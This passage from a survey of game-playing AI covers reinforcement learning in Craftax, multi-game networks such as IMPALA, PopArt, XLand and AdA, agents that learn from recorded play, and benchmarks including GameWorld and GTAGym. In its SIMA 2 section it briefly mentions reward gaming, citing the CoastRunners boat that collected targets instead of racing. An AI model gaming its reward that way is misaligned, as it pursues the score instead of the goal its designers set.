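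The full version of Craftax is much harder. It has 67 achievements, and the last one requires beating a boss on the eighth level of the dungeon. A single game can last 100,000 steps. An agent may also have to take a risk now for a benefit much later, such as gathering materials for armour outside while monsters are around.

Cornelisse's PPO agent earned 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps, using a fairly small network of 14 million weights. It learned to make armour and cast fireballs, and got as far as the sixth level. It is among the clearest examples of reinforcement learning in this section because it used no human recordings or language model and learned everything from the game's own rewards.

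The rewards are well spaced for this kind of learning. Cornelisse let an untrained network play 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps each, and it unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It easily made a wooden pickaxe by accident, but it placed a stone in about 1% of games and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. Once the agent learns to do these things on purpose, it has a better chance of reaching the next achievement by accident. NetHack's score gives no such clear sequence of goals.

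Cornelisse concluded that an agent can't reach the other 53 achievements by accident and has to learn to reach them. That is probably true of the hardest ones, but 1,000 games are too few to show it for all 53. An achievement that random play unlocks once in 10,000 games would most likely not appear in that sample. But in 20 billion steps, enough for two million games of 10,000 steps each, random play would unlock it about 200 times.

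## One trained network that plays many games

Cornelisse's network could play only Craftax. Other researchers have trained one network, with one set of weights, on dozens of games at once, and recently on more than a thousand. They hope that skills from one game will help in others, including games outside the training set. The first such networks learned from rewards, but most of the recent ones learn mainly by copying recorded play, so it is less clear what reinforcement learning still adds.

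### Why games get in each other's way

In a shared network, a change to the weights that improves play in one game may spoil it in another. Suppose two games depend on a single weight $w$. The first needs $w = 1$, the second needs $w = -1$, and training minimises the sum of the squared errors:

$$(w-1)^2 + (w+1)^2$$

The minimum is at $w = 0$, which suits neither game. A larger network can learn to recognise the game and use different weights for each, but its capacity is still limited.

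Unequal rewards make the conflict worse. If scores in the first game are ten times as large, its squared errors count 100 times as much, and the minimum moves to about 0.98. The network then plays the first game well at the expense of the second. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) observed that many algorithms favour games with large or frequent rewards.

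DQN turns every positive reward into 1, but returns can still differ greatly between games. A game that gives a point every second produces much larger returns than one that gives a point every minute. Returns also grow as the agent improves, so researchers can't choose the right scale for each game in advance.

Games also differ in their controls. The same Atari button fires a gun in one game and makes the character jump in another. In modern games, a key's effect can also change with the situation. *ZETA* (2026), which describes an agent for big-budget commercial games, lists this among the main obstacles to playing them for long periods.

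### IMPALA and the DMLab-30 tasks

Training on many games at once also takes a huge amount of play. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) noted in *IMPALA* that earlier methods could need a billion frames and several days for a single task. IMPALA divides the work between "actors", programs that each play their own copy of a game, and a "learner", which adjusts the network's weights. To train one network on many games, researchers give different games to different actors. With 500 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, IMPALA handled 250,000 frames a second, or about 21 billion a day.

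The learner has usually changed the weights by the time an actor's experience reaches it, so the experience comes from a slightly outdated policy. A correction called V-trace multiplies the error at each step by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{actor}}(a \mid s)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and the upper limit of 1 is a typical setting. If the actor moved left with probability 0.5 and the learner would now do so with probability 0.2, the step counts for 40% of its normal weight. If the learner's probability has risen to 0.8, the ratio is 1.6, and V-trace cuts it to 1 because large ratios make learning erratic.

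DMLab-30 is a set of 30 first-person tasks in DeepMind's three-dimensional research environment. They involve navigation, memory, planning, laser tag and language. The tasks have the same physics and camera, which makes it easier for one network to share what it learns across them than across Atari's unrelated games. One IMPALA network trained on all of them averaged 49.4% of the human score, with each task capped at 100%. Espeholt and colleagues also found positive transfer, meaning that training on the tasks together improved performance.

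### How PopArt evens out the rewards

Hessel and colleagues added a method called PopArt to IMPALA. For each game $i$, it keeps a running average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the returns. The critic has a separate output $n_i$ for each game, which predicts the return on a normalised scale:

$$V_i(s) = \sigma_i\, n_i(s) + \mu_i$$

The actor and critic then both learn from the normalised error

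$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s)$$

where $G$ is the estimated return. Suppose returns average 1,000 in one game, with a standard deviation of 500, and average 2 in another, with a standard deviation of 1. If the critic predicts the average in both, a return of 1,500 in the first game and a return of 3 in the second each give an error of 1. Without PopArt, the errors would be 500 and 1.

Updating these statistics creates a new problem, because it changes the meaning of everything the critic has already learned. If $\mu$ rises from 2 to 3 and $\sigma$ from 1 to 2, a normalised prediction of 0.5, which used to stand for a return of 2.5, would suddenly stand for 4. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights $w$ and constant $b$ of the critic's last layer at the same moment:

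$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

In the example, the normalised prediction becomes $(0.5 + 2 - 3)/2 = -0.25$, which still stands for $2 \times (-0.25) + 3 = 2.5$.

Only the critic learns which game it is dealing with, and the agent no longer needs the critic once training is over. The policy has to recognise the game from the screen. These are the human-normalised scores of a single network, in percent:

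| Test | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| DMLab-30, mean | 58.4 | 72.8 |
| 57 Atari games, rewards clipped, median | 59.7 | 110.7 |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards, median | 0.3 | 107.0 |

The first IMPALA score is higher than the 49.4% above because Hessel and colleagues enlarged the original set of actions, which had made some DMLab-30 tasks impossible. The last row shows the effect of reward scales most clearly. With the original Atari rewards, the ordinary network learned almost nothing in a typical game, while PopArt scored only a few points lower than it did with clipped rewards.

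This was the first single network to pass the human median on all 57 Atari games. Rainbow, which trained a separate network for each game, had already reached about twice that median, so sharing one network across games may still have lowered scores, though the algorithms and the amount of practice also differed. The results are also weak evidence of how well the network would handle new tasks, because only two of the DMLab-30 tasks had separate test versions and none of the Atari games did.

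### XLand: training on generated games

A program can generate a great many games for a network to practise on. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, in which DeepMind generated both the three-dimensional worlds and the games that agents play in them. A game might ask one player to bring a purple ball to a yellow floor and another to keep it away. The agent sees the world in first person and receives a description of its goal. The last agents trained played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

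Training combined three processes:

1. A population of agents learned from rewards with deep reinforcement learning.
2. A program selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents at that stage.
3. Each new generation of agents began by learning to imitate the best agent of the previous one, then went on to improve on it.

The researchers measured progress by percentiles instead of the average score. Suppose one agent scores 100% on 80 tasks and zero on 20, while another scores 70% on all 100. The first has the higher average, 80%, but its tenth percentile is zero, compared with 70% for the second. Judging agents by their low percentiles favours those that can handle nearly every task over those that excel at most tasks and fail the rest.

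The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, and people couldn't do those tasks either. The agents learned without human recordings. The held-out tasks included hand-made games such as hide and seek, so the agents could apply what they had learned to goals they hadn't been trained on. But the physics, objects and controls stayed the same, and the agents received a description of the goal. An agent starting an unfamiliar commercial game has neither advantage.

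### AdA: learning within a few attempts

In 2023, another DeepMind team used an expanded version of XLand to train an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). This version could hide some of the rules from the agent. For instance, two objects might turn into a third when they touch, and the agent would have to discover this by experiment.

AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory, and training maximises the total reward over all $K$ attempts:

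$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right]$$

where $R_k$ is the reward from attempt $k$. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of three doors, and the agent can open one door per attempt. Over five attempts, an agent without memory earns $5/3$, or about 1.7, on average. An agent that remembers what it has tried finds the right door on its first, second or third attempt, with equal probability, and returns to it each time after that. It earns 5, 4 or 3, which averages 4.

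Reinforcement learning favours this strategy because it yields a higher return, so nobody has to program it. Training slowly changes the weights until the network can learn a new task quickly in its memory, with no further changes to the weights. Researchers call this training process meta-reinforcement learning, and they call the resulting ability in-context learning.

AdA used a large transformer as its memory and trained mainly on tasks at the edge of its ability. On new tasks with hidden rules, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did. It did better with a larger network, a longer memory and more varied training tasks.

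Of the agents that learned without recordings of human play, AdA probably comes closest to learning an unseen game quickly. But its test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks, so training had already covered how the objects looked, how to move and what kinds of rules applied.

### Copying recorded play

XLand and AdA depended on fast simulators that report a reward. Most commercial games run at normal speed and don't provide a convenient reward or a way to restart a task thousands of times. Recordings of play are easier to collect across many games, so researchers turned to behaviour cloning.

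Google DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, used one transformer for Atari games, robot control and conversation, 604 tasks in all. In the same year, another group trained a "multi-game decision transformer" on recordings of 41 Atari games, then fine-tuned it on five others. This network receives a target return $R$ as well as the history of the game:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, R)$$

In training, $R$ is the return that the recorded player later earned, so the network learns what both good and bad play look like. When the network plays, the researchers set $R$ to a high value. As Luo and colleagues point out, this picks out good behaviour from the recordings but can't replace exploration that never took place. If no recorded player found a key, setting a higher $R$ gives the network no information about where it is.

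Both systems learned their games mostly from recordings of agents that had learned through reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning combined these agents' skills in one network, but the agents had already discovered most of those skills.

SIMA, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, learned from recordings of people playing. It plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse and follows short written instructions such as "climb the ladder". In some of the recordings, one person played while another watched and gave instructions. Training on nine commercial games together gave better results than training on each separately. When one game was left out of training, the agent still played it nearly as well, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. This is good evidence of transfer, but the tasks were brief and relied on skills that many games share, such as moving around and using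 objects.

SIMA 2, built on a Gemini model, followed in 2025. It can reason about longer instructions and talk to the player as it acts. It completed more tasks than SIMA in games left out of training, including the Viking survival game ASKA. Moufarek and Bolton describe its play as human-like across games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim.

### Game-TARS: one set of controls for every game

An agent trained with commands made for Minecraft can't use them in a racing game. *Game-TARS* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, describes an agent that controls the computer by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys. It can therefore learn from recordings of almost any computer game and of ordinary office work. The training data contained over 500 billion tokens (small pieces of text, images or actions), including more than 20,000 hours of play.

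These basic controls are harder to learn. With fewer than 10 billion tokens of training data, they gave no better results in Minecraft than actions aimed at items on the screen. They did better only after the researchers added much more data, which they could do without redesigning the controls for each game.

The recordings registered key presses slightly late, so the screen could show an action's effect before the action appeared in the recording. A network trained on this data learns to infer an action from its effect, which is useful for labelling videos, as VPT did, but does not help it decide what to do next. The researchers corrected the timing by comparing recorded mouse movements with the cursor's position on the screen.

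Repetition was another difficulty. Over 90% of the recorded actions were the same as the one before, so a network could score well by always repeating its last action. Game-TARS therefore gives the $k$th identical action in a row a weight of

$$\omega = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

Suppose a player walks forward for ten steps and then turns. With equal weights, the turn accounts for 9% of the training signal. With the new weights, the ten forward steps have a total weight of about 2 and the turn has a weight of 1, so the turn's share rises to about a third.

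The researchers also asked players to say what they were thinking as they played. The network learned from these comments to reason at important moments and act without delay the rest of the time. In Minecraft, it succeeded about twice as often as the previous best agent. In 3D browser games it had not trained on, it played almost as well as people who were new to them.

### NitroGen: 40,000 hours of video

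In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper source of recorded actions. Some gameplay videos include a picture of the controller in a corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as the player presses it. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a second network to read the controller. It identified buttons correctly in 96% of frames on average, and was somewhat less accurate for the joysticks. They then hid the picture so that the agent couldn't copy the actions from it.

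NitroGen uses a single frame to choose the next 16 gamepad actions. It takes no instructions, and the game pauses while it computes its actions. At first, the agent too often did nothing, so the researchers discarded stretches of gameplay with little activity from the training data. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

Without extra training on particular games, NitroGen completed between 38% and 62% of its tasks on average, depending on the type of game and task. Many of these games could have appeared in its training videos. For a test on an unseen game, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the videos, then trained the network on 30 hours of recordings from it. They compared this with an identical network that had seen only those 30 hours. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in a 3D action role-playing game:

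| Task | Trained from scratch | NitroGen, then 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | 48.3 | 73.3 |
| Navigation | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| Mechanics particular to the game | 63.3 | 66.6 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 52%" comes from the first row, where 73.3 is 52% more than 48.3. The improvement is only 5% in the last row, and it averaged 10% in a second game, a dungeon crawler seen from above. In that second game, doubling the recordings helped more than training on a thousand other games, since a new network with 240 hours of recordings completed 76.0% of the tasks, while NitroGen with 120 hours completed 65.6%.

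So NitroGen learned skills useful in many games, such as dodging and attacking, but far less about the rules of an unfamiliar one. Luo and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a study of 120 training set-ups, where greater variety in the training worlds improved performance in related worlds but helped little in distant ones.

NitroGen's tests also require little memory. The researchers found no benefit from showing it more than one past frame, but they had chosen tasks in which the opening screen makes clear what to do. Its makers say it can't plan far ahead.

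### Lumine 2 finishes full-length games

*Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that played for hours at a time. It learned from recordings of Genshin Impact, a large fantasy adventure, and completed the first part of the game's story. With no further training, it also completed long missions in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which both have much in common with Genshin Impact. Its memory held only the last 20 frames and notes from its earlier reasoning.

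The agent Lumine 2 trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, reports that it finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a role-playing game set in a futuristic city, in 23.7 hours. It also finished Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. It plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and the game keeps running while it chooses its next action. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, it builds on a general model with nine billion weights and acts every 200 milliseconds. At that rate, the Cyberpunk run involved about 427,000 decisions.

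Lumine 2 keeps the last 24 seconds of play in detail, about 120 frames, which lets it follow a fight. It also keeps a record of its earlier reasoning that covers several minutes, from which it can recover why it entered a building. Both memories fit on one consumer graphics card that is also running the game.

The agent also completed the story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that was absent from its training data. The expansion has new missions and places but largely the same controls, combat and menus, so it is closer to a set of new levels than to a new game. Games that were entirely missing from Lumine 2's training, such as Phantom Blade Zero, were a harder test. Faisal counts 14 of these among the 35 games in the evaluation and says the agent made hours of progress in each, which is less than finishing them. Faisal notes that the published material doesn't give success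 rates or the number of retries, so it is unclear how reliably the agent plays.

Zou concludes that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck, and the recurring failures suggest that agents are now limited more by memory and in-context learning. An agent whose memory covers only minutes has to rely on the game's map and mission list for anything it learned an hour ago. It may also discover an unusual rule in a new game, forget it and have to discover it again.

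*ZETA* instead splits the agent into a fast part that reacts to the screen and a slower part that reasons about the task and manages the memory. The agent can then keep moving while it reasons.

### What each network learned from

| System | Training data | Training signal | Controls | Test on unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with PopArt | own play, 57 Atari games or 30 DMLab tasks | reward | Atari joystick or first-person movement | none |
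| XLand agents | own play, 700,000 generated games | reward, plus imitation of earlier agents | first-person movement | new games from the same world, no practice |
| AdA | own play, generated games with hidden rules | reward over several attempts | first-person movement | new games from the same world, a few attempts |
| Gato | recordings for 604 tasks, mostly by trained agents | recorded actions | different for each task | fine-tuning on a few new tasks |
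| Multi-game decision transformer | recordings by trained agents, 41 Atari games | recorded actions and returns | Atari joystick | fine-tuning on five games |
| SIMA | human play with instructions, nine games | recorded actions | keyboard and mouse | games left out in turn, no practice |
| SIMA 2 | human play, then own play | recorded actions, then scores from Gemini | keyboard and mouse | new games, with and without practice |
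| Game-TARS | over 20,000 hours of play and other computer use | recorded actions and spoken thoughts | keyboard and mouse | browser games and simulators, no practice |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of video, over 1,000 games | recorded actions | gamepad | fine-tuning on 30 or more hours |
| Lumine | recordings of Genshin Impact | recorded actions | keyboard and mouse | two similar games, no practice |
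| Lumine 2 | over 10,000 hours, 134 games | recorded actions | keyboard and mouse | one expansion and 14 games |

All the networks that play commercial games learned first from recordings, while those that learned from rewards alone were limited to research environments or Atari. A network trained on recordings starts with purposeful behaviour that reinforcement learning might take billions of steps to find. This training also explains how Lumine 2 could finish a story that gives almost no score along the way.

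### What reinforcement learning still adds

A network that only copies people can't learn directly from its own mistakes. If it walks into a corner that no recorded player entered, the recordings don't show how to get out. Reinforcement learning lets the network practise in the situations it gets into, and rewards it for results instead of for resembling a person.

Luo and colleagues describe an agent called Gamer that was trained in three stages. It learned first from about 2,400 hours of play from several games, then from about 1,000 hours of annotated play from Honkai: Star Rail, and finally from reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. On two side quests left out of training, its success rates rose from 34.4% and 47.9% after the first stage to 80.0% and 83.6% after the third. Some of the gain may come from the second stage rather than from reinforcement learning.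 The quests also belong to a game the agent knew well, so the results are evidence that practice improves skill in a familiar game, but not that it produces skill in a new one.

SIMA 2 takes this a step further because it can practise without a reward from the game or new human recordings:

1. A Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. A Gemini model watches the attempt and scores it.
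4. The next version of the agent trains on the scored attempts.

Google DeepMind found that this helped the agent succeed more often at tasks it had previously failed, including tasks in a game it had not trained on. The method removes the need to write a reward for every game, a requirement that had kept reinforcement learning out of most commercial titles. But if the Gemini model scores a failed attempt as a success, the agent learns to repeat the failure, much as the boat in CoastRunners learned to collect targets instead of racing.

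Agents can also practice in generated games. Luo and colleagues describe Player-1, which first learned from 6,044 recorded games and then used reinforcement learning in 16 artificial environments. It succeeded in 38% of a set of Minecraft tasks, compared with 13% for the best alternative tested. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

A smaller network trained on games also avoids much of the delay that hurt large general models in the real-time shooter. On four sets of game tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 when the games paused for it and 17.6 when they didn't. Even before its reinforcement learning stage, Gamer, which has eight billion weights, saw its average fall only from 33.9 to 29.5 without the pauses.

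Reinforcement learning may also help with the in-context learning that Lumine 2 lacks. Recordings of skilled players rarely show anyone working out a game's rules, because most of the players already know them. AdA's training rewarded this kind of learning by giving the agent several attempts and counting the reward from all of them. Doing the same in a game like Cyberpunk 2077 would be much harder, since one playthrough takes about a day and a useful discovery might not help until hours later. Google DeepMind has started research on an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which plans can take months. Moufarek and Bolton say the game requires agents to learn new skills without losing old ones, and to remember far more than current models can hold in context.

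## What a good result shows about the agent

An agent that finishes a game may have learned it well. It may also have started with a lot of information about the game, or relied on other software for part of the work. In either of those cases, the same agent could do badly in another game.

### How much do people rely on what they already know?

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game with ladders, spikes, monsters, a key and a door. People who had never seen it finished in about two minutes. The researchers then changed how the game looked but not how it worked. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, so nothing about a ladder suggested climbing. In another, objects of the same kind no longer looked alike. When they removed the visual clues together, people needed more than 20 minutes.

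A curiosity-driven agent, like the one that found the vest in Doom, needed about four million actions to finish the original game, or around 37 hours of continuous play according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Replacing the objects with blocks hardly slowed the agent, because it didn't know what a ladder was in the original game either.

The agent therefore took roughly 1,100 times as long as people did on the original game. If it takes no longer on the fully disguised version, the ratio falls to about 110. The visual clues would then account for a factor of ten, leaving most of the gap unexplained. Some of the rest must also come from experience, because the researchers couldn't remove everything people know. The players still expected the game to have a goal, and they knew to avoid a spot where they had just died.

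Whether a comparison between an agent and a person is fair depends on what the tester wants to learn. To judge a learning algorithm, a tester can remove as much of the person's advantage from prior knowledge as possible, or compare two agents that both start untrained. To find out whether a machine can pick up a new game as well as a person, a tester has no reason to exclude the person's experience or the machine's earlier training. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, prior knowledge would count against both, but nobody knows how to measure how much of it a person has.

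### What language models have read about a game

A language model's training data may include walkthroughs, wikis and forum discussions of a popular game, so it can have learned where to find diamonds in Minecraft without ever playing it. A good result in such a game is weaker evidence that the model can work out rules for itself.

However, a model that has read about a game may still play it badly. Kenny chose NetHack as a test partly because a model could explain a monster or an item well and then fail to use that knowledge at the right moment. The Gemini agents in Minecraft had the same trouble with the dragon's healing crystals. So a win in a well-documented game shows something about planning and execution, even if the strategy came from a guide.

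One way to estimate the effect of reading is to test the same models on an older game and a new one of the same kind. The research organisation Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, which came out nearly ten years ago, and its 2026 sequel.

### General models and specialists in Slay the Spire

Epoch AI's test, SpireClimb, requires a model to read the screen, click on the right things and keep playing for a long time without help. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. The hardest difficulty gives a very different picture:

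| Win rate at the hardest difficulty | Best general model | Specialist | Top human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 20% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 90% (Amber Eye) | about 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% (GPT-6 Astra) | 62–77% (AlphaDefect, without search) | about 95% |

The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so Astra's higher score there doesn't mean that it plays the sequel better. But if the models had depended mainly on ten years of written advice about the original, they should have done much worse in the new game. Mantell and Stewart conclude that prior knowledge alone doesn't explain the scores on the original. That seems right, although the sequel keeps much of the original's design, so advice about the first game may still help.

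The specialists are much stronger, but they needed far more practice. Amber Eye trained on 13.8 million games, which would take a person almost 1,600 years of nonstop play at an hour a game. It could also search in a simulator. 8e9f connected it to the real game through a modified version of CommunicationMod, an add-on that lets a program control the game, so Amber Eye didn't have to read the cards from a picture.

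Amber Eye shows that a program can learn the game to a very high standard through trial and error. The general models show how well an agent can play without that training, as it would have to in an unfamiliar game. To reach Amber Eye's level of play in another card game, a developer would have to write a new simulator and train a new network.

### What the surrounding software contributes

Luo and colleagues suggest asking, for any game-playing system, what the game or the workflow supplies and what it leaves to the AI. Headlines often omit this. Leong (2026) says in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours* that the four agents won without human assistance or modifications to the game. That is accurate but incomplete, because the agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a library that people wrote.

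A programming library like this can help the agent by giving it information that a player can't see and by turning a long series of key presses into one command. Pausing the game while the model computes its next action also helps, and it can turn a test of reactions into a test of planning.

The harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and stores its notes, can matter as much as any of these. Buntz (2026) reports in R&D World that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The second harness contained no advice about the games but let the model build on its earlier work, as a person would, so the higher score is arguably the better measure of what the model can do.

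If a harness labels the enemies or suggests a strategy, its programmers have solved part of the game for the agent. Testers can find out how much a harness contributes by removing parts of it. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six popular games with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, which a tester can switch on and off.

### GameWorld: the same conditions for every model

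If two teams use different harnesses, a difference between their models' scores may come from the software rather than the models. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave every model the same harness. Its test has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including 2048, Minesweeper, Pac-Man and a copy of Minecraft. The game pauses while the model chooses its next action.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and interface. The model either controlled the keyboard and mouse directly, giving exact screen coordinates, or chose a named action such as "move left", which a fixed program converted into key presses. Models that could use both interfaces played with each. Both interfaces accepted only one command at a time, so the model couldn't use a script to carry out a whole manoeuvre.

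GameWorld reads the result from the game's internal variables. Many other tests ask a second AI model to judge the screen, which can introduce mistakes. GameWorld records whether the agent met its target and how far it got. If the task is to collect 20 coins and the agent collects 15, it scores 0.75 for progress and 0 for success.

The agents often made some progress but were far from completing tasks reliably, and even the best was well below human level. They did better at quick reactions and symbolic puzzles than at timing, finding their way around and coordinating long tasks. They had similar weaknesses with both interfaces, so awkward controls probably weren't the main problem.

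The researchers also built a version without pauses, in which a slow answer can be as bad as a wrong one. A high score in the paused version would show that an agent makes good decisions, but not that it makes them in time. It also wouldn't show that the agent can discover a game's rules, because the prompt includes the rules and the controls.

### GTAGym: missions from a commercial game

Big commercial games are much harder to score automatically than small browser games. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *GTAGym* by dividing 75 story missions from the crime game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V) into short tasks. They rebuilt 103 of these as three-dimensional scenes in a web browser, where a program can check the outcome. Another 47 are shooting tasks that use images from the game.

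The simulation normally pauses while the model thinks, then runs for up to a second while it holds down the keys it has chosen. In one setup, the model receives its instructions as text and sees at most the last ten exchanges. In the other, the instructions appear only in the first screenshot, and OpenAI's Codex harness compresses the history instead of cutting it off. These are some of the success rates, in percent, for GPT-6 Astra and for people:

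| Task (number of tasks) | Astra, recent history only | Astra, Codex harness | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on foot (16) | 97.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Driving on roads (20) | 66.7 | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Following a target (6) | 83.3 | 94.4 | 100 |
| Intercepting a target (13) | 5.1 | 41.0 | 82.1 |
| Evading pursuers (16) | 18.8 | 25.0 | 81.3 |
| Flying (8) | 0 | 8.3 | 45.8 |
| All 150 tasks | 66.4 | 70.9 | 89.8 |

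Astra is further behind people in the hardest situations than its overall score of 70.9% suggests. On the 37 tasks that involve intercepting, evading or flying, it succeeded about 27% of the time and people about 74%. A plan for catching a moving car soon goes out of date, unlike a plan for reaching a fixed place. Pausing the game doesn't remove this difficulty, because the agent still has to predict where the car will be.

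All six models scored 0.9 to 10 points higher overall with the Codex harness. The instructions were harder to find in that setup, so the improvement probably came from better handling of the history. Astra's large improvement at interception is less certain than the others because its results there varied a lot between runs.

Unlike GameWorld, GTAGym takes its tasks from a commercial game's story and can generate new training tasks within limits that the user sets, such as routes of 200 to 500 metres with two to five turns. But the scenes are reconstructions and the missions are cut into pieces, so completing them doesn't show that an agent could finish GTA V.

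### Togelius and colleagues' argument

Julian Togelius, one of the researchers who in 2011 proposed measuring intelligence on randomly drawn games, argued with colleagues in 2026 that general game playing is still far off. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they think a general agent should learn an unfamiliar game from scratch in roughly the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without huge amounts of simulated play. They propose testing this on the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, a challenge they say "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

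The argument depends on claims about three kinds of AI system and about what games measure. Several of them look different after the results of September to December 2026.

**Reinforcement learning produces specialists.** Togelius and colleagues argue that agents trained this way need millions or billions of simulated plays and then fail when someone changes a colour or moves an object. The experiments with altered Atari games support this, and Amber Eye's 13.8 million games are consistent with it. The claim is weaker for networks trained on many games. Lumine 2 made hours of progress in commercial games it had not been trained on, although it learned mainly by copying people.

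**Planning needs a fast and accurate simulator.** Most modern games don't come with one. Antithesis's successful search in NetHack, for example, depended on returning to saved points. Agents such as DreamerV3 learn their own simulators, but this takes a lot of play or recordings.

**Language models no longer fail at every game they haven't seen.** GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Popular Science quotes the paper as calling the result of playing an unseen game "almost certain failure". Togelius had been even blunter after a game benchmark was updated for language models: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them" (NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*). Their view still has some support from simple arcade games, where Li and colleagues, who include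 Togelius, found that language models had persistent trouble with spatial reasoning and basic planning.

One objection is that the agents' successes depend on software made for one game, such as Mineflayer for Minecraft. But Astra wrote its own harness for NetHack, and the software that helped it on ARC-AGI-3 wasn't specific to any game. An agent that builds the tools it needs partly answers the objection, provided it can also build them for a game with no source code to consult.

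Some language models now improve with practice at a game. Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a board game it chose partly because models were unlikely to know it well from training. It at first found little evidence that models learned from experience. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten plays. Epoch AI says an experienced person takes two to four hours to play the game once, so ten plays would take that person 20 to 40 hours, which is very close to the amount of practice that Togelius and colleagues have in mind.

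A high score on the same test doesn't show that an agent improved with practice. GPT-6 Astra scored above the median human but apparently didn't improve much, or it would have been among the first models to do so.

An AI that can't handle a new game is unlikely to cope with the real world, which is less controlled and more complicated, but it may succeed at a particular job. Togelius and colleagues argue that models have in effect mastered programming, which they regard as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback. Models became good at this work while they were still bad at unfamiliar video games. Failure at new games may, however, be a warning about jobs where the rules keep changing.

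Skill at programming doesn't always produce good play either. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra did best, but its programs won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. An hour is very little time by comparison, since people could improve their programs over many versions. The best predictor of a model's score was how much it had practised against strong opponents during the hour.

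Togelius and colleagues can fairly reply that no agent has yet passed their test or a similar one. ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers do not advance until the player acts, and neither has the fast three-dimensional action of many games on Steam. Lumine 2 plays such games without pauses, but making progress in 14 unfamiliar games is far less than winning 100. No published result shows an agent finishing an unfamiliar game in real time with a human amount of practice.

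Optimists can reply that the argument relied on specific weaknesses, and that some of them had largely disappeared by the end of the year. They can also object to the demand that an agent start from scratch, because people don't. The paper itself says that good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". An agent that had never seen a ladder, a key or a shop would have a disadvantage that no human player has.

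The evidence so far still supports the conclusion that AI can't learn an arbitrary commercial game as quickly as a person, but it no longer supports the explanation that language models have no way to learn from long experience. The proposed test would be most informative if the AI and the human players could both use general knowledge of the world but had no knowledge of the particular game, including from guides and recordings. This would be fairly easy to arrange by testing on new games soon after their release.

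### Does training on games improve anything else?

Togelius and colleagues treat performance in games as evidence of wider ability. Whether practice at games produces that ability is a separate question. Researchers can test this by training a model on a game, then comparing it with the original model on tasks unrelated to the game.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called ViGaL. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with seven billion weights, which can read text and images, on Snake and a puzzle about rotating objects. Its scores rose on tests of visual mathematics and on questions from many academic subjects, although the training had included no equations or worked solutions. Snake helped more with problems about coordinates, while the rotation puzzle helped more with angles and lengths. This suggests that the model learned something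 from the content of each game.

In lmgame-Bench, Hu and colleagues found that training a model on a single game improved its results in other games and in planning tasks outside the benchmark. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a model by having it play against itself. After practising only Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, it scored a little over 8% higher on mathematics and on general reasoning.

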